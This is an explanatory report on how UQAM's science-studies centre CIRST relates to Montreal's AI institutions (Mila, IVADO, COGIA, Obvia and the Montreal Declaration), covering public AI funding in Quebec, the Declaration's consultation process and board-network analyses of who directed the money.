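# CIRST and Montreal's AI institutions: Obvia, Mila and the Montreal Declaration

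## CIRST and the growth of AI in Montreal up to 2017

The Centre interuniversitaire de recherche sur la science et la technologie (CIRST) is a research centre where historians, sociologists, philosophers and economists study science and technology. It dates from 1986 and is based at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM). Its field, science and technology studies (STS), examines how people make, fund and use science and technology, and how societies argue over them. An STS researcher studying a new medical technique might ask who promised what to get funding, and whose expertise counted when a government had to decide on it.

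Over the past decade, Montreal has become a world centre of artificial intelligence, and CIRST now has some prominent neighbours in the field. Mila, the Quebec AI institute, specialises in deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The Montreal Declaration is a set of ten ethical principles for responsible AI, which Université de Montréal and the province's research funder published in December 2018. Obvia, an observatory led by Université Laval in Quebec City, studies the effects of AI and digital technology on society. CIRST researchers have been part of this AI community and have also criticised how governments funded it and who ran it.

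How closely CIRST is tied to Montreal's AI institutions depends on what counts as a tie. Two institutions may share a member, a grant, a university or a project, or one may be studying the other. These ties are easy to confuse in Montreal, where a few universities employ most of the people involved.

### Forty years of studying science

CIRST began as two teams funded by Actions structurantes, a programme run by Quebec's Ministry of Education in the 1980s. The programme had $70 million (all sums here are in Canadian dollars) to create 800 research jobs in some forty university teams. Each team received $1.75 million over five years and had to spend 90% of it on employment. According to CIRST's *Mission et vision*, two of the social science teams were at UQAM: CREST, which worked on the social evaluation of technologies, and CREDIT, which studied the control and transfer of Canadian energy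 technology. They merged in 1992 and took the present name in 1994. CIRST's *Rapport annuel 05-06* gives 1986 as the founding year because both teams started work then.

The first director, Camille Limoges, had been the founding deputy minister of Quebec's science ministry and had co-written the province's first science policy. The centre therefore already had ties to science policy when its researchers later criticised Quebec's AI policy. It also depends on public research money. The Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ), the provincial funder, supported it as a "strategic grouping" from 1999 to 2014 and has done so again since 2017. According to CIRST's *History*, UQAM added master's and doctoral programmes in STS in 2010.

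CIRST's *Cocktail anniversaire* (2026), published for the centre's fortieth anniversary, lists 40 current regular members, 27 associate members, and 190 graduate students and postdoctoral fellows. Florence Millerand directs the centre. Mila, for comparison, describes a community of more than 1,400 people.

CIRST also runs two service units. One of them, the Observatoire des sciences et des technologies (OST), builds databases of scientific activity and uses them for scientometrics, the statistical study of scientific output, such as how much a province publishes in a given field. The OST has completed more than 500 commissions for public, semi-public and private bodies. CIRST's documents differ on when the unit was founded (1996 in the anniversary presentation, 1997 in the statutes) and when it joined the centre (2002 or 2003). Yves Gingras, a historian and sociologist of science at UQAM,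 and Vincent Larivière of Université de Montréal direct the OST.

The second unit, the Bureau des initiatives numériques (BIN), dates from 2018. It helps CIRST members and other academics with computational methods, from collecting and managing data to modelling and visualising the results. BIN staff also helped with the data for CIRST's study of who runs AI in Quebec.

### What it means to be a member

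Most of the later links between CIRST and the AI institutions are through individuals, so the obligations of membership matter. CIRST's statutes define regular, associate, emeritus and student members (CIRST, 2025).

Regular members of CIRST are professors at Quebec institutions of higher education, or researchers in the centre's field. A candidate needs the votes of two thirds of the regular members present at an assembly. The appointment lasts three years, and the centre can renew it if the member still meets the criteria. To meet these criteria, regular members must fit most of their research into the centre's programme, win peer-reviewed grants, publish regularly in the field and supervise graduate students. They must also name CIRST as an affiliation on publications from its programme.

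Under CIRST's statutes, regular members must make the centre their main research commitment even when they also belong to another research group. The statutes therefore allow for membership in more than one group. It is ordinary for a regular member to join Obvia or collaborate with someone at Mila, and doing so does not imply an agreement between CIRST and either institution.

Associate membership is open to professors, researchers and professionals in the field, and to postdoctoral fellows working under a regular member, who take part in the centre's activities but do not meet all the criteria for regular membership. The executive committee admits them by simple majority, also for three years. They may not hold a job that conflicts with the centre's activities, and they cannot vote in the assembly, where voting is limited to regular members and two student representatives. An associate's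 post at another institution is therefore weaker evidence of a tie between that institution and CIRST than a regular member's, because associates are not required to devote most of their research to CIRST and do not help decide its direction.

Because CIRST membership runs in three-year terms, a name on the 2026 membership list does not show whether that person was a member in 2018. A claim that "a CIRST member" sat on a committee needs the dates of both the person's membership and their committee service.

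### From a small laboratory to a public priority

Mila's history starts in 1993, when Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at Université de Montréal, founded a research laboratory there. Neural networks were then out of fashion and stayed so for years. In *The role of system-building agency in regional path creation*, Gherhes, Vorley and colleagues (2021) used documents and 32 interviews with people in Montreal's AI scene to reconstruct what followed. In their account, Bengio's group survived because he turned down better-paid offers elsewhere and kept training students in Montreal, and because the federal government kept funding this kind of basic research when hardly anyone else was interested.

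The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) was an important channel for that money. It had run a programme on AI and robotics since 1983 and later supported one on neural computation. Bengio worked with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun in the network around CIFAR, and people now call the three the godfathers of deep learning. The grants did not require a commercial purpose. In 2006 Hinton and colleagues published a breakthrough on neural networks, and interest in the field revived under the new label "deep learning". By then, a small group in Montreal had been working on neural networks for more than a decade.

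This story calls for some caution. Gherhes and colleagues interviewed 32 people in April and May 2018, a time of great excitement, and 14 of them came from AI start-ups, compared with three from universities and research. The claim that the scientists would have left Canada without public grants rests on what these interviewees remembered or supposed. Still, it is hard to dispute that a long period of public funding was followed by a sudden rush.

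Companies rushed into AI in Montreal around 2016. Bengio co-founded Element AI, which grew very fast. In November 2016, Google announced a deep learning laboratory in Montreal and $4.5 million for eight researchers, including Bengio. In January 2017, Microsoft announced plans to expand Maluuba, a local start-up it had bought, and $7 million in research grants for Université de Montréal and McGill University.

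Public funding reached a new scale on 6 September 2016, when the federal government awarded Université de Montréal $93,562,000 over seven years for "Data Serving Canadians", a project on deep learning and optimisation. The Government of Canada's *Canada First Research Excellence Fund* (2016) lists the award as one of 13 that shared $900 million. The money went to IVADO, the Institute for Data Valorization, a data science and AI institute of Université de Montréal, Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal.

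The federal grant turned IVADO from an existing alliance into a large institute. HEC Montréal's *IVADO receives a $93.6 M grant from Canada First* (2016), published on the day of the award, shows that IVADO already had a chair of its executive committee and some 70 industrial partners and collaborators. The partners had committed $110.4 million and the three schools $30.1 million, which with the grant made a total budget of $234.1 million. *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec* (Colleret and Gingras, 2020), a CIRST research note, therefore simplifies slightly when it states that the three schools established IVADO with this grant.

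### 2017: two governments, one committee and a new Mila

Ottawa and Quebec both made AI a priority in March 2017. The federal government put CIFAR in charge of a $125 million national AI strategy built on three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. Quebec promised $100 million over five years for an AI "cluster", a concentration of laboratories, companies and investors. The Gouvernement du Québec's *Décret 222-2017* (2017), dated 22 March, also authorised a grant of up to $50 million to Université de Montréal for the same emerging cluster. This grant may well have been the first part of the $100 million, but the premier's office did not mention the decree when it presented the plan in May. Adding the two sums could therefore count the same money twice.

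Colleret and Gingras put Mila's share of the federal strategy at $44 million, the same figure Mila gives in *Un pôle mondial d'intelligence artificielle au Québec* (2021), a brief to the provincial government. Gherhes and colleagues put Quebec's part at $40 million. Mila and its critics agree on the size of these early grants but disagree about whether the money was well spent and who got to direct it. Colleret and Gingras added up the sums and traced the board memberships to make their case.

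On 15 May 2017 the premier's office announced the Comité d'orientation de la grappe en intelligence artificielle (COGIA), a committee to draw up a plan for the cluster (*100 millions de dollars pour la création de la grappe québécoise*, press release, CNW, 2017). Pierre Boivin, head of the investment company Claridge, and Guy Breton, rector of Université de Montréal, co-chaired it. Seven of the twelve members came from business and five from universities. Bengio attended as an observer for Mila, alongside the director of IVADO, a McGill computer scientist and two senior civil servants.

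Two of COGIA's five university members were from Université de Montréal, and the others were from Polytechnique, McGill and HEC. The HEC member also chaired IVADO's board. Nobody on the committee, including the observers, represented UQAM, Université Laval or Université de Sherbrooke. CIRST therefore had no institutional voice on the committee where Quebec's AI strategy took shape, even indirectly through UQAM, its host university. That absence does not explain the criticism CIRST researchers published three years later, which concerned public money, and it would be unfair to reduce their argument to a grievance about representation.

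In the same months, Mila changed from a research centre within Université de Montréal to a non-profit organisation. Mila (2018) dates the change to July 2017, while Mila's current website gives 2018. The earlier statement is closer to the event and agrees with Colleret and Gingras, who date the incorporation to the summer of 2017, so 2017 is the better date. The new institute had its own board and could bring researchers from several universities together off campus, with companies as partners. CIRST has remained much more closely tied to the university system; its statutes require a director appointed under UQAM's procedures.

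The sources also differ a little on who founded the new Mila. Colleret and Gingras name four institutions: Université de Montréal, McGill, Polytechnique and HEC. Mila says Université de Montréal and McGill created it "in close collaboration with" the other two, which would make Polytechnique closer to a supporting partner than a founder.

### The universities they share

In 2020 five universities recognised CIRST as a research unit, and two of them were also founders of Mila. The table's list of Mila's founders comes from Colleret and Gingras, and its list of universities that recognised CIRST comes from the description of CIRST printed with their note.

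| Institution | CIRST in 2020 | Mila in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| UQAM | Host; recognised it | No founding role |
| Université de Montréal | Recognised it | Founder |
| Polytechnique Montréal | Recognised it | Founder |
| Université Laval | Recognised it | No founding role |
| Université de Sherbrooke | Recognised it | No founding role |
| McGill University | Not on the list | Founder |
| HEC Montréal | Not on the list | Founder |

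The overlap has since grown, at least formally. Mila now also hosts professors from Laval and Sherbrooke, and UQAM is the only one of the five missing from Mila's description of its university community.

Université de Montréal recognises CIRST and helped found Mila, but these ties do not show that the two worked together. Larivière, who co-directs CIRST's observatory, works at the same university as Bengio, but that alone is not evidence that they collaborated.

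The overlap comes closer to an organisational link through the office of Université de Montréal's vice-rector for research. CIRST's statutes reserve the term "partner institution" for a university that formally commits money or services to the centre as part of its FRQ grant application. Each partner's vice-rector for research, or a delegate, sits on a committee that normally meets at least once a year. Marie-Josée Hébert, Université de Montréal's vice-rector for research, was a member of COGIA in 2017, so her office could in principle deal with both CIRST and COGIA. But the CIRST committee handles the centre's finances and its fit with the universities' plans, and the statutes give it no part in dealings with AI institutes. Showing a joint project would require more specific evidence, such as a grant naming both parties or a signed agreement, and none has been found between CIRST and Mila,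 IVADO or COGIA for the years up to 2017.

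## 2017 to 2018: the Montreal Declaration and the founding of Obvia

On 2 and 3 November 2017, Université de Montréal and the FRQ held a forum on socially responsible AI at Montreal's Palais des congrès. At its close, the organisers presented a draft declaration with seven principles. They spent the next year consulting the public and published the final Montreal Declaration, with ten principles, on 4 December 2018. Obvia's founders had announced the new observatory the day before.

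### The first draft

According to *Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018), nine people wrote the seven-principle version of the Declaration. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher, and Christophe Abrassart, a design professor, both at Université de Montréal, directed the consultation. The nine were Dilhac, two other philosophers, a law professor, a public health professor, two people from IVADO and two computer scientists from Mila, Yoshua Bengio and Joëlle Pineau. None came from UQAM or Université Laval, which had also been absent from the advisory committee COGIA. Marie-Josée Hébert, a vice-rector who sat on COGIA, was also on the forum's scientific committee, and her office coordinated the Declaration project.

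The draft had one short principle for each of seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The organisers used "principle" to mean a statement of how to act on a value, such as increasing well-being or respecting autonomy. The drafters kept the wording simple and uncontroversial so that the public could interpret it and expand on it.

### A year of consultation

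The organisers held about fifteen workshops with more than 500 citizens, experts and industry representatives. Dilhac and Abrassart say in one place that the workshops ran for three months and in another that they ran from February to October 2018. The longer period is more likely, since one workshop took place in Paris on 9 October. Most sessions were either three-hour "citizen cafés" in public libraries or day-long events.

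Participants started from short stories set in 2025. At one Montreal library, eight residents discussed a city where self-driving cars ran at 50 km/h in lanes fenced off by barriers, while cyclists and pedestrians protested. The residents wrote their worries on sticky notes, talked for about 45 minutes and used coloured dots to vote on the most pressing issues. They then had to propose measures for 2018 to 2020 and write the front page of an imaginary newspaper from March 2020. Theirs announced the first public workshop on how to live with self-driving vehicles. A group of researchers and experts, given a story about AI and jobs, imagined a digital insurance fund of 2 billion, funded by AI's productivity gains.

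The organisers' main reason for consulting laypeople is that AI affects everyone, so everyone should have a say. They also borrow an argument from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose a question has a right answer and each person has a 60% chance of finding it. If three people vote independently, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, and larger groups do better. If each person has only a 40% chance, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and larger groups do worse. The argument therefore works only if people are right more than half the time and do not influence each other.

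Workshops break the independence condition of Condorcet's result because participants talk to each other. Dilhac and Abrassart accept this, but argue that well-run discussion makes each person more competent and that holding many sessions compensates for the small size of each one. This only partly works, because every table started from the same draft and a shared set of stories, so separate groups could lean the same way for the same reason. Condorcet's result also applies only to questions with a correct answer, whereas the organisers describe public ethics as a choice between competing values.

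The organisers wanted groups as diverse as possible in social background, gender, generation and ethnicity. The groups had nearly equal numbers of men and women, but the organisers reported that a large majority of participants had post-secondary education and were between 19 and 34.

People could also contribute in writing. *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus* (Gibert, 2018) summarised the 83 responses to an online questionnaire of 35 questions, five for each draft principle. When asked whether an autonomous weapon may kill a human being or an animal, a very large majority said no. About fifteen briefs also arrived by the deadline at the end of April 2018, including ones from Quebec's privacy commission, the order of engineers, a technology industry association and the Montreal AI Ethics Meetup, a discussion group.

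### From seven principles to ten

The final text, Montréal Declaration Responsible AI's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), has ten principles and, under them, 62 narrower rules. The principles are not listed in order of importance.

| Principle | Main demand | Relation to the 2017 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | AI should help all sentient beings to live better | Kept |
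| Autonomy | AI should increase people's control over their lives | Kept; took in parts of "knowledge" |
| Privacy and intimacy | People need protection from intrusive AI and data collection | Kept and widened |
| Solidarity | AI should not weaken bonds between people and generations | New |
| Democratic participation | AI must be understandable and open to public control | Rewritten from "democracy" |
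| Equity | AI should contribute to a just society | Came out of "justice" |
| Diversity inclusion | AI should not narrow ways of living | Came out of "justice" |
| Prudence | Developers must anticipate harm and try to avoid it | New |
| Responsibility | Humans remain answerable for decisions | Kept |
| Sustainable development | AI must be compatible with the planet's limits | New |

The principle of democratic participation changed a great deal between the 2017 draft and the final 2018 version. In the draft, AI was supposed to encourage informed participation in public life, cooperation and democratic debate. In the final version, AI must be subject to democratic "scrutiny, debate, and control", which puts obligations on the people who build and use it.

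One of the workshop stories shows what these obligations would mean. A judge has to decide whether to put a defendant on probation. An algorithm predicts that the defendant will probably reoffend, but it doesn't account for a new rehabilitation programme, because the programme is too recent to have produced any data. The judge overrules the algorithm and grants probation.

Under the Declaration, the people who built this system would have to understand how it works. The decision should also be justifiable in language that the people concerned understand. The justification has to give the most important factors behind the decision, in the form expected from a human decision-maker. The defendant would need to know which facts about her raised her risk score, not just that the score was high. She or her lawyer could then point out that the rehabilitation programme was missing. Because a court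 is a public authority, the code should also be open to everyone, unless publishing it would create a serious danger. Under a separate principle, on responsibility, a human should make the final decision wherever time and circumstances permit.

The English wording leaves a gap, though, because it requires the justification to be in language understood by the people who use the system "or" by those who live with the consequences. Under a literal reading, an explanation that only the judge could follow would be enough. That is probably not the intended meaning, but a company or ministry looking for the least demanding interpretation could adopt it.

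### Did the consultation come too late?

The sharpest criticism of the process came in a brief by Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine, who supported public consultation but objected that experts had written the principles before asking anyone else. They argued that the draft could steer the whole debate and that the consultation might then legitimise an existing document. They wanted the public to help decide the contents from the beginning. They also argued that democratic goodwill would achieve little unless governments regulated the industry.

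This account of their brief comes from Gibert, one of the nine drafters, who worked for IVADO as an ethics adviser. He reports the criticism fairly bluntly, which counts in his favour, but it was criticism of his own work.

Dilhac and Abrassart defend the order of events by arguing that the draft was meant only to start the discussion. In their description, experts supply reliable information and ethicists help participants clarify their arguments, but neither group should reason for the citizens and then ask for their approval. The organisers also acknowledge that the Declaration is more than a record of what people said in the workshops, because expert committees analysed the proposals afterwards and wrote the recommendations.

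The text changed considerably after the consultation, which suggests that the process was not a rubber stamp. Dilhac and Abrassart list five possible new principles from the workshops: diversity, equity, prudence, explainability and environmental sustainability. Explainability became a central part of democratic participation, and the other four became separate principles. The privacy principle also moved towards a specific demand from Quintal and her co-authors, who had complained that the draft seemed to treat data sharing as the default. The final text gives people extensive control over the collection of their data and bars services from making access conditional on giving up that control.

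The concern about steering has more support. Five of the seven original values still have their own principle in the final text, and all nine original drafters are among its eighteen authors. The stories also presented the spread of AI as a given, so participants mostly discussed how to live with it.

The format seems to have mattered too. Two philosophy students ran looser sessions with much shorter stories, including one at the Maison d'Haïti in April 2018 with secondary school students and retirees. The story there was about a smart refrigerator, which other groups had also discussed. This group talked about cooking as a way of showing affection, and about what people lose when a machine takes over part of it. According to the organisers, no other type of consultation had raised these issues. This was only one session, but it suggests that a different starting point could have produced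 a somewhat different list.

Some participants objected to organising society through technology at all. Dilhac and Abrassart take the objection seriously but reply that criticism alone will neither stop innovation nor change its course. They offer no evidence for this important claim. If public criticism can change which technologies get money and support, helping to write principles is only one way to influence AI, and perhaps not the best.

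Workshop participants largely agreed with Quintal and her co-authors on regulation. Every table named legal provisions, training for all and independent bodies to oversee AI as its three priorities. The organisers accepted that some areas would need new laws. The Declaration itself has no penalties or enforcement body.

### CIRST and the people behind the Declaration

None of the eighteen authors lists CIRST as an affiliation in the credits published by Montréal Declaration Responsible AI. Nine were at Université de Montréal and three at Université Laval. Only one, the computer scientist Sébastien Gambs, was at UQAM, and his only link to CIRST was the shared university.

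The credits do not prove that every author was outside CIRST, because the Declaration was not part of the centre's research programme and members had no duty to name CIRST on it. Settling the matter would take a full membership list from 2017 and 2018. CIRST's bulletin *L'expreST, novembre 2017* (2017) identifies Yves Gingras and Marie-Hélène Parizeau as regular members at the time. Neither is among the authors or the workshop participants who agreed to have their names published. Marie-Jean Meurs, who coordinates HumanIA, a UQAM group that CIRST listed as an affiliated team in 2022, is not on the participant list either, but she could have attended without being named.

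Other research centres had a much more visible role. Four of the authors belonged to the Centre de recherche en éthique, and others came from centres that study public law, organisations, and work and globalisation. So the organisers brought in scholars from outside computer science, but mainly ethicists and lawyers rather than STS researchers.

One of the written briefs grew out of an evening discussion of the Declaration at UQAM. Gibert does not name the organisers, so the brief links the Declaration to UQAM but not to CIRST. The brief proposed that governments break up the big technology monopolies and consider a guaranteed income funded by a tax on automation or capital. The Declaration is milder. Under its diversity principle, a varied supply of AI services should prevent monopolies from forming.

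The FRQ is a firmer link, because it funded CIRST and was Université de Montréal's partner in launching the Declaration. But sharing a funder does not make CIRST a partner in the Declaration. The partners Dilhac and Abrassart name for the autumn consultations were a student committee, a coalition for cultural diversity and trade union members.

CIRST was, however, starting to study AI as a social phenomenon. Its *L'expreST* (2018) announced a reading group on social studies of artificial intelligence for 20 December 2018, sixteen days after the Declaration came out.

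### Obvia: studying the effects

In May 2018, while the workshops were still under way, Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, and the FRQ called for proposals for a more permanent institution, an observatory on the social effects of AI and digital technology. The winning project is now called Obvia. Université Laval's *L'Observatoire international sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique* (2018) announced it on 3 December, with $7.5 million from the FRQ over five years and nearly 160 researchers. Université Laval would lead it at first, with Lyse Langlois, a professor of industrial relations, as scientific director.

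The budget was small for a network of that size, at $1.5 million a year, or a little over $9,000 per researcher if divided equally. It was Quebec's main new investment in studying the effects of AI, but it was far smaller than IVADO's 2016 federal grant for developing AI, which was worth more than $13 million a year. The comparison is rough, since IVADO's money had to pay for technical research and Obvia's members already had university posts.

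The Montreal Declaration sets out how people ought to develop and use AI. Obvia was founded to study how AI affects individuals, organisations and communities, in areas such as jobs, health, education and justice. The Declaration contains a rule against discrimination, for example, while a researcher at Obvia might examine whether a company's AI system for screening job applicants rejects more women than men.

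The two jobs overlapped because Obvia was also supposed to propose solutions and inform decisions. Obvia and the Declaration also had people in common, including Langlois, who was one of the Declaration's eighteen authors.

Université Laval announced Obvia as a research network, with no mention of powers to inspect systems or handle complaints, so it left open the regulatory gap that Quintal and her co-authors had pointed to. Several of the other briefs had called for an independent body to supervise AI, which the order of engineers called an "observatory". CIRST members took part in Obvia's work after its founding, a more direct link between the centre and the observatory than anything in the Declaration's credits.

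### What organisations did with the Declaration

Both organisations and individuals could sign the Declaration, and some turned it into practical tools. Antoine Congost of IVADO reviewed the results at an Obvia industry event in June 2024. His account appears in *Action IA* (2024), a collective report edited by Lesly Nzeusseu Kouamou, Nicolas Martin and Pierrich Plusquellec. Quebec's financial markets regulator and a group called Algora Lab had published recommendations for finance, and the Université de Montréal hospital centre had made an online guide for health entrepreneurs. Mila and Obvia had each adopted the Declaration in their internal charters or drawn on it.

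Obvia had also turned the principles into a questionnaire for AI professionals and decision-makers to use on their own systems. IVADO, Obvia and a third partner included it among the tools for a project to help six organisations introduce chatbots responsibly. Obvia had thus moved some way from studying AI's effects towards advising the people who deploy it.

Plusquellec, Obvia's director for work with industry, described a more concrete use. He had co-founded EmoScienS, a start-up whose software reads users' emotions from their faces while they sit at a screen. He reported that the team drew on the Declaration's principles when it decided to store no images and to let users control the tool at all times. This is the report's clearest case of principles affecting a product's design, though the account comes from the product's co-founder.

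Most signatories still found the Declaration relevant in 2024, according to Congost, and some used it to attract staff, funding and partners. But few reported any change inside their own organisations. Some found the principles too theoretical to apply, and some thought ethics hurt competitiveness. Congost gave no figures, so it is unclear how many reported changes, but he had worked on promoting the Declaration and had little reason to play down its effects. His explanation was that regulation and certification, which might have pushed companies to act, were still too rare or too weak. Quintal and her co-authors had predicted something similar in 2018.

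## 2019 to 2022: CIRST's studies of Quebec's AI policy and of Mila

By 2020, CIRST researchers were studying the institutions that had received most of Quebec's AI money. The most detailed of these studies is the research note by Maxime Colleret, then a doctoral student at UQAM and a student member of CIRST, and Yves Gingras, a regular member. They wanted to know who had persuaded governments to pay for AI and who then managed the money. They worked from budgets, press reports, public registers and lists of board members, so the note's only link between CIRST and Mila is that CIRST researchers studied Mila.

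### Adding up the money

Colleret and Gingras counted $960.3 million in public funding that governments and public bodies had announced for AI in Quebec since 2016. More than half of it, $563.5 million, was for four organisations. Scale AI, a consortium that brings AI to supply chains, accounted for $290 million, and Mila for $144 million. IVADO and IVADO Labs, a non-profit that helps companies adopt AI, accounted for $129.5 million between them. In 2019 alone, by their count, Quebec gave the four organisations just over $80 million, about $20 million more than the annual budget of the FRQ branch that funds all the natural sciences and engineering.

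The $960.3 million total includes $8 million in loans and $132 million that the province and its pension fund manager, the Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec, invested in the start-up Element AI. Unlike research grants, loans and investments can in principle be recovered. Without them, the total is $820.3 million. Mila's figure includes the whole $100 million that Quebec had promised for the Montreal AI cluster, but it may be too high because the advisory committee COGIA recommended only $80 million for Mila.

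The $144 million announced would come to almost $29 million a year if spread evenly over five years, but Mila's accounts for the year ending in March 2019 show about $14.5 million from the two governments. They also show $194,000 in industry sponsorship and $264,000 in research contracts, which together equal about 3% of the public contribution. Industry was therefore paying for very little of Mila that year, although Colleret and Gingras write that Mila and IVADO behave essentially like industrial research centres.

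Mila had published accounts, but IVADO Labs and Scale AI had filed none with the federal corporate registry when the researchers checked. Quebec's economy ministry had their financial reports but refused an access request because the documents contained "strategic commercial information".

Colleret and Gingras also failed to get answers from CIFAR, which gave research chairs to twenty Mila researchers in 2018 and 2019. Nine of the twenty had affiliations with companies such as Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Samsung. In the French original, *L'intelligence artificielle au Québec* (2020), Colleret and Gingras report that they called CIFAR many times and nobody explained how it awarded the chairs or what the money was for when the holder worked at a company.

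### Who sat with whom

For the second half of the note, the authors collected the names of people who sat on the main boards and advisory committees in September 2019. The list covered Mila, IVADO Labs, Scale AI, COGIA, the federal AI advisory council, several branches of CIFAR, and the Creative Destruction Lab (CDL), a programme for start-ups at HEC. The authors drew the network in Gephi, a free mapping program. Two people had a link if they sat on the same body, and a stronger link if they shared several. The program places linked people close together, so anyone who connects several boards ends up near the middle.

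Colleret and Gingras ranked people by degree centrality, the number of other people each person is directly linked to. Suppose a board has ten members, a committee has eight, and only one person sits on both. That person has 9 + 7 = 16 links, while someone who sits only on the board has nine. Large committees produce many links, and members count as linked even if they never speak to or agree with each other.

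Yoshua Bengio had links to 77 people. The next most central people had 43. (The authors give 88 both as the number of people and as the maximum number of links. One of these must be off by one, but the ranking is unaffected.)

| Person | Links | Main posts | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 77 | Scientific director of Mila and IVADO; co-founder of Element AI; COGIA observer | All three |
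| Hélène Desmarais | 43 | Chair of HEC, IVADO Labs and CDL; co-chair of Scale AI | Academic, economic |
| Martha Crago | 43 | Vice-principal of McGill; boards of Mila and Scale AI; COGIA | All three |
| Andrea Lodi | 42 | Polytechnique professor; boards of IVADO Labs and Scale AI; CDL | Academic, economic |
| Magaly Charbonneau | 41 | Inovia Capital; CDL; board of Mila | All three |
| Pierre Boivin | 37 | Head of Claridge; chair of Mila; co-chair of COGIA; federal council | All three |
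| Gilles Savard | 36 | Director of IVADO; boards of IVADO Labs and Scale AI; COGIA observer | All three |
| Robert Gagné | 35 | HEC; board of IVADO Labs; CDL; COGIA | All three |
| Patrick Pichette | 35 | Inovia Capital; board of IVADO Labs; COGIA | Political, economic |
| Chris Arsenault | 34 | President of Inovia Capital; CDL; COGIA | Political, economic |

The last column measures multipositionality, which means holding posts in several fields at once. The term comes from the sociologist Luc Boltanski, who thought such people carry ways of talking and thinking from one field to another and help a group see itself as a group. All ten people were active in at least two fields and six in all three, though the paper's own list of posts includes no political one for Charbonneau.

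This result is less striking than it sounds. A seat on COGIA or the federal council counted as political, a role at Mila or IVADO as academic, and a post at Scale AI, IVADO Labs, CDL or a technology company as economic. Boivin, an investment executive, counted as academic because he chaired Mila's board. People became central by sitting on several of these bodies, so most of them were almost bound to fall into more than one field, and the particular overlaps are better evidence than the overall count.

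### Eighty million dollars for Mila

Boivin's case is the clearest. He became co-chair of COGIA in May 2017 and chair of Mila's board that July. In May 2018, COGIA recommended that Quebec invest $80 million in Mila, $65 million at first and the other $15 million once Mila met certain milestones. COGIA's other co-chair, Guy Breton, headed one of Mila's founding universities.

Colleret and Gingras use a standard definition, under which a person has a conflict of interest if somebody relies on their judgement and they have an interest that tends to interfere with it. Boivin seems to meet this definition, because Quebec had asked for his advice while he had a duty to an institute that stood to gain from it. Colleret and Gingras say that his position broke no law, since the federal conflict of interest act covers only public office holders, but that some people might see an apparent conflict.

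In Boivin's defence, Mila is a non-profit, so the grant didn't enrich him as a shareholder. Quebec had also promised money for the AI cluster before it formed COGIA, and two senior civil servants observed the committee's work. But his firm, Claridge, also co-owned property in Mile-Ex, the neighbourhood where Mila has its offices, and Microsoft moved its Montreal laboratory into one of those buildings in 2018. Whether Boivin or Breton withdrew when COGIA discussed Mila would matter a good deal, but the paper doesn't report it.

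The note's broader claim about COGIA is weaker because its evidence dates from June 2020, two years after COGIA made its recommendations. The note lists six COGIA members and observers with roles at Mila, five at CDL, and three each at Scale AI and the venture capital firm Inovia. Some of these overlaps may have arisen after the recommendations, although Boivin's post at Mila came before them.

### Contact and control

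The paper concludes from the network that Bengio was the most influential person in Quebec AI. He may well have been, but the 77 links only measure whom he could meet. Evidence of influence would come from minutes, votes or interviews about who changed whose mind. The paper also says that organisations he partly led would control more than $550 million. About half of that was Scale AI's, where he was a board member but not the chair.

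The network leaves out Obvia. Including it would have added social scientists and a university outside the Montreal group, making the network look a little less closed. It would have made little difference to the findings on who ran the big budgets, since Obvia's $7.5 million is less than 1% of the authors' total. The authors mention Obvia once, because its brochure advertised a cocktail party that Element AI held for politicians at the National Assembly.

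Neither Mila, Bengio nor the Quebec government appears to have published a reply to the note. There is still a good case for concentrating the money. In 2017 Montreal had a world-class group in one fast-growing field, and rich companies were hiring researchers in that field. Spreading the same money across every university might have kept none of them. Bengio had already turned down better-paid offers, and according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site, one of Mila's goals is to keep AI out of the hands of large technology companies. It's also hard to find advisers who understand a small field and have no stake in it.

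That last point is a good reason to ask such people for advice, but a weaker reason to let them dominate the committee. COGIA could have included researchers from universities that weren't going to share in Mila's grant. Colleret and Gingras also object to the concentration itself. They argue that Quebec produces about 1% of the world's scientific publications, so it should make sure it has people in many fields who can use the other 99%.

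### The nanotechnology precedent

CIRST researchers have tried to explain why governments agreed to pay so much by studying technoscientific promises, which are public claims about what a technology will bring. Those who make such promises offer a solution to a public problem and ask for money or support now, usually with a warning about falling behind. If results disappoint, the funding stops, which is why the sociologist Pierre-Benoît Joly compares these promises to speculative bubbles.

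Colleret and Khelfaoui (2020) compared Quebec's AI policy with its earlier enthusiasm for nanotechnology in *D'une révolution avortée à une autre?*. Mahdi Khelfaoui, of the Université du Québec à Trois-Rivières, had written CIRST research notes with Gingras, who also commented on this article.

In 2001 a government advisory council told Quebec that nanotechnology would be a third technological revolution. It said carbon nanotubes could make cables a hundred times stronger than steel and six times lighter. It called applications of nanotubes imminent but said they needed much more research. The council wanted $100 million on top of the $10 million already offered. Quebec created NanoQuébec, and universities eventually acquired nearly $400 million in buildings and equipment, with the province paying about half.

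Companies were much less excited. Of twenty large firms that consultants contacted in 2003, only Hydro-Québec was doing nanotechnology research. In 2006 NanoQuébec's president predicted that products containing nanotechnology would sell for 2.6 trillion dollars a year by 2014. Consulting firms put the world nanotechnology market at 40 to 75 billion dollars in 2018. The gap is enormous, though the figures may not be comparable, since the prediction could include the full price of a car with a nanotechnology coating. In December 2014 NanoQuébec merged with a polymer consortium and dropped "nano" from its name.

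Colleret and Khelfaoui found much the same language in COGIA's 2018 strategy. The committee wrote that AI would radically change Quebec's economy, and that robots would cook and clean for elderly people so they could stay at home longer. It expected AI to contribute US$15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, and warned that the investments announced so far would at most keep Quebec in the race. Colleret and Khelfaoui see ethics documents, including the Montreal Declaration, as part of the same promotion of AI.

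The comparison is a convincing account of how promoters ask for money, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a technology will work. People make grand promises about technologies that succeed as well as ones that fail.

### Element AI and the forecasts

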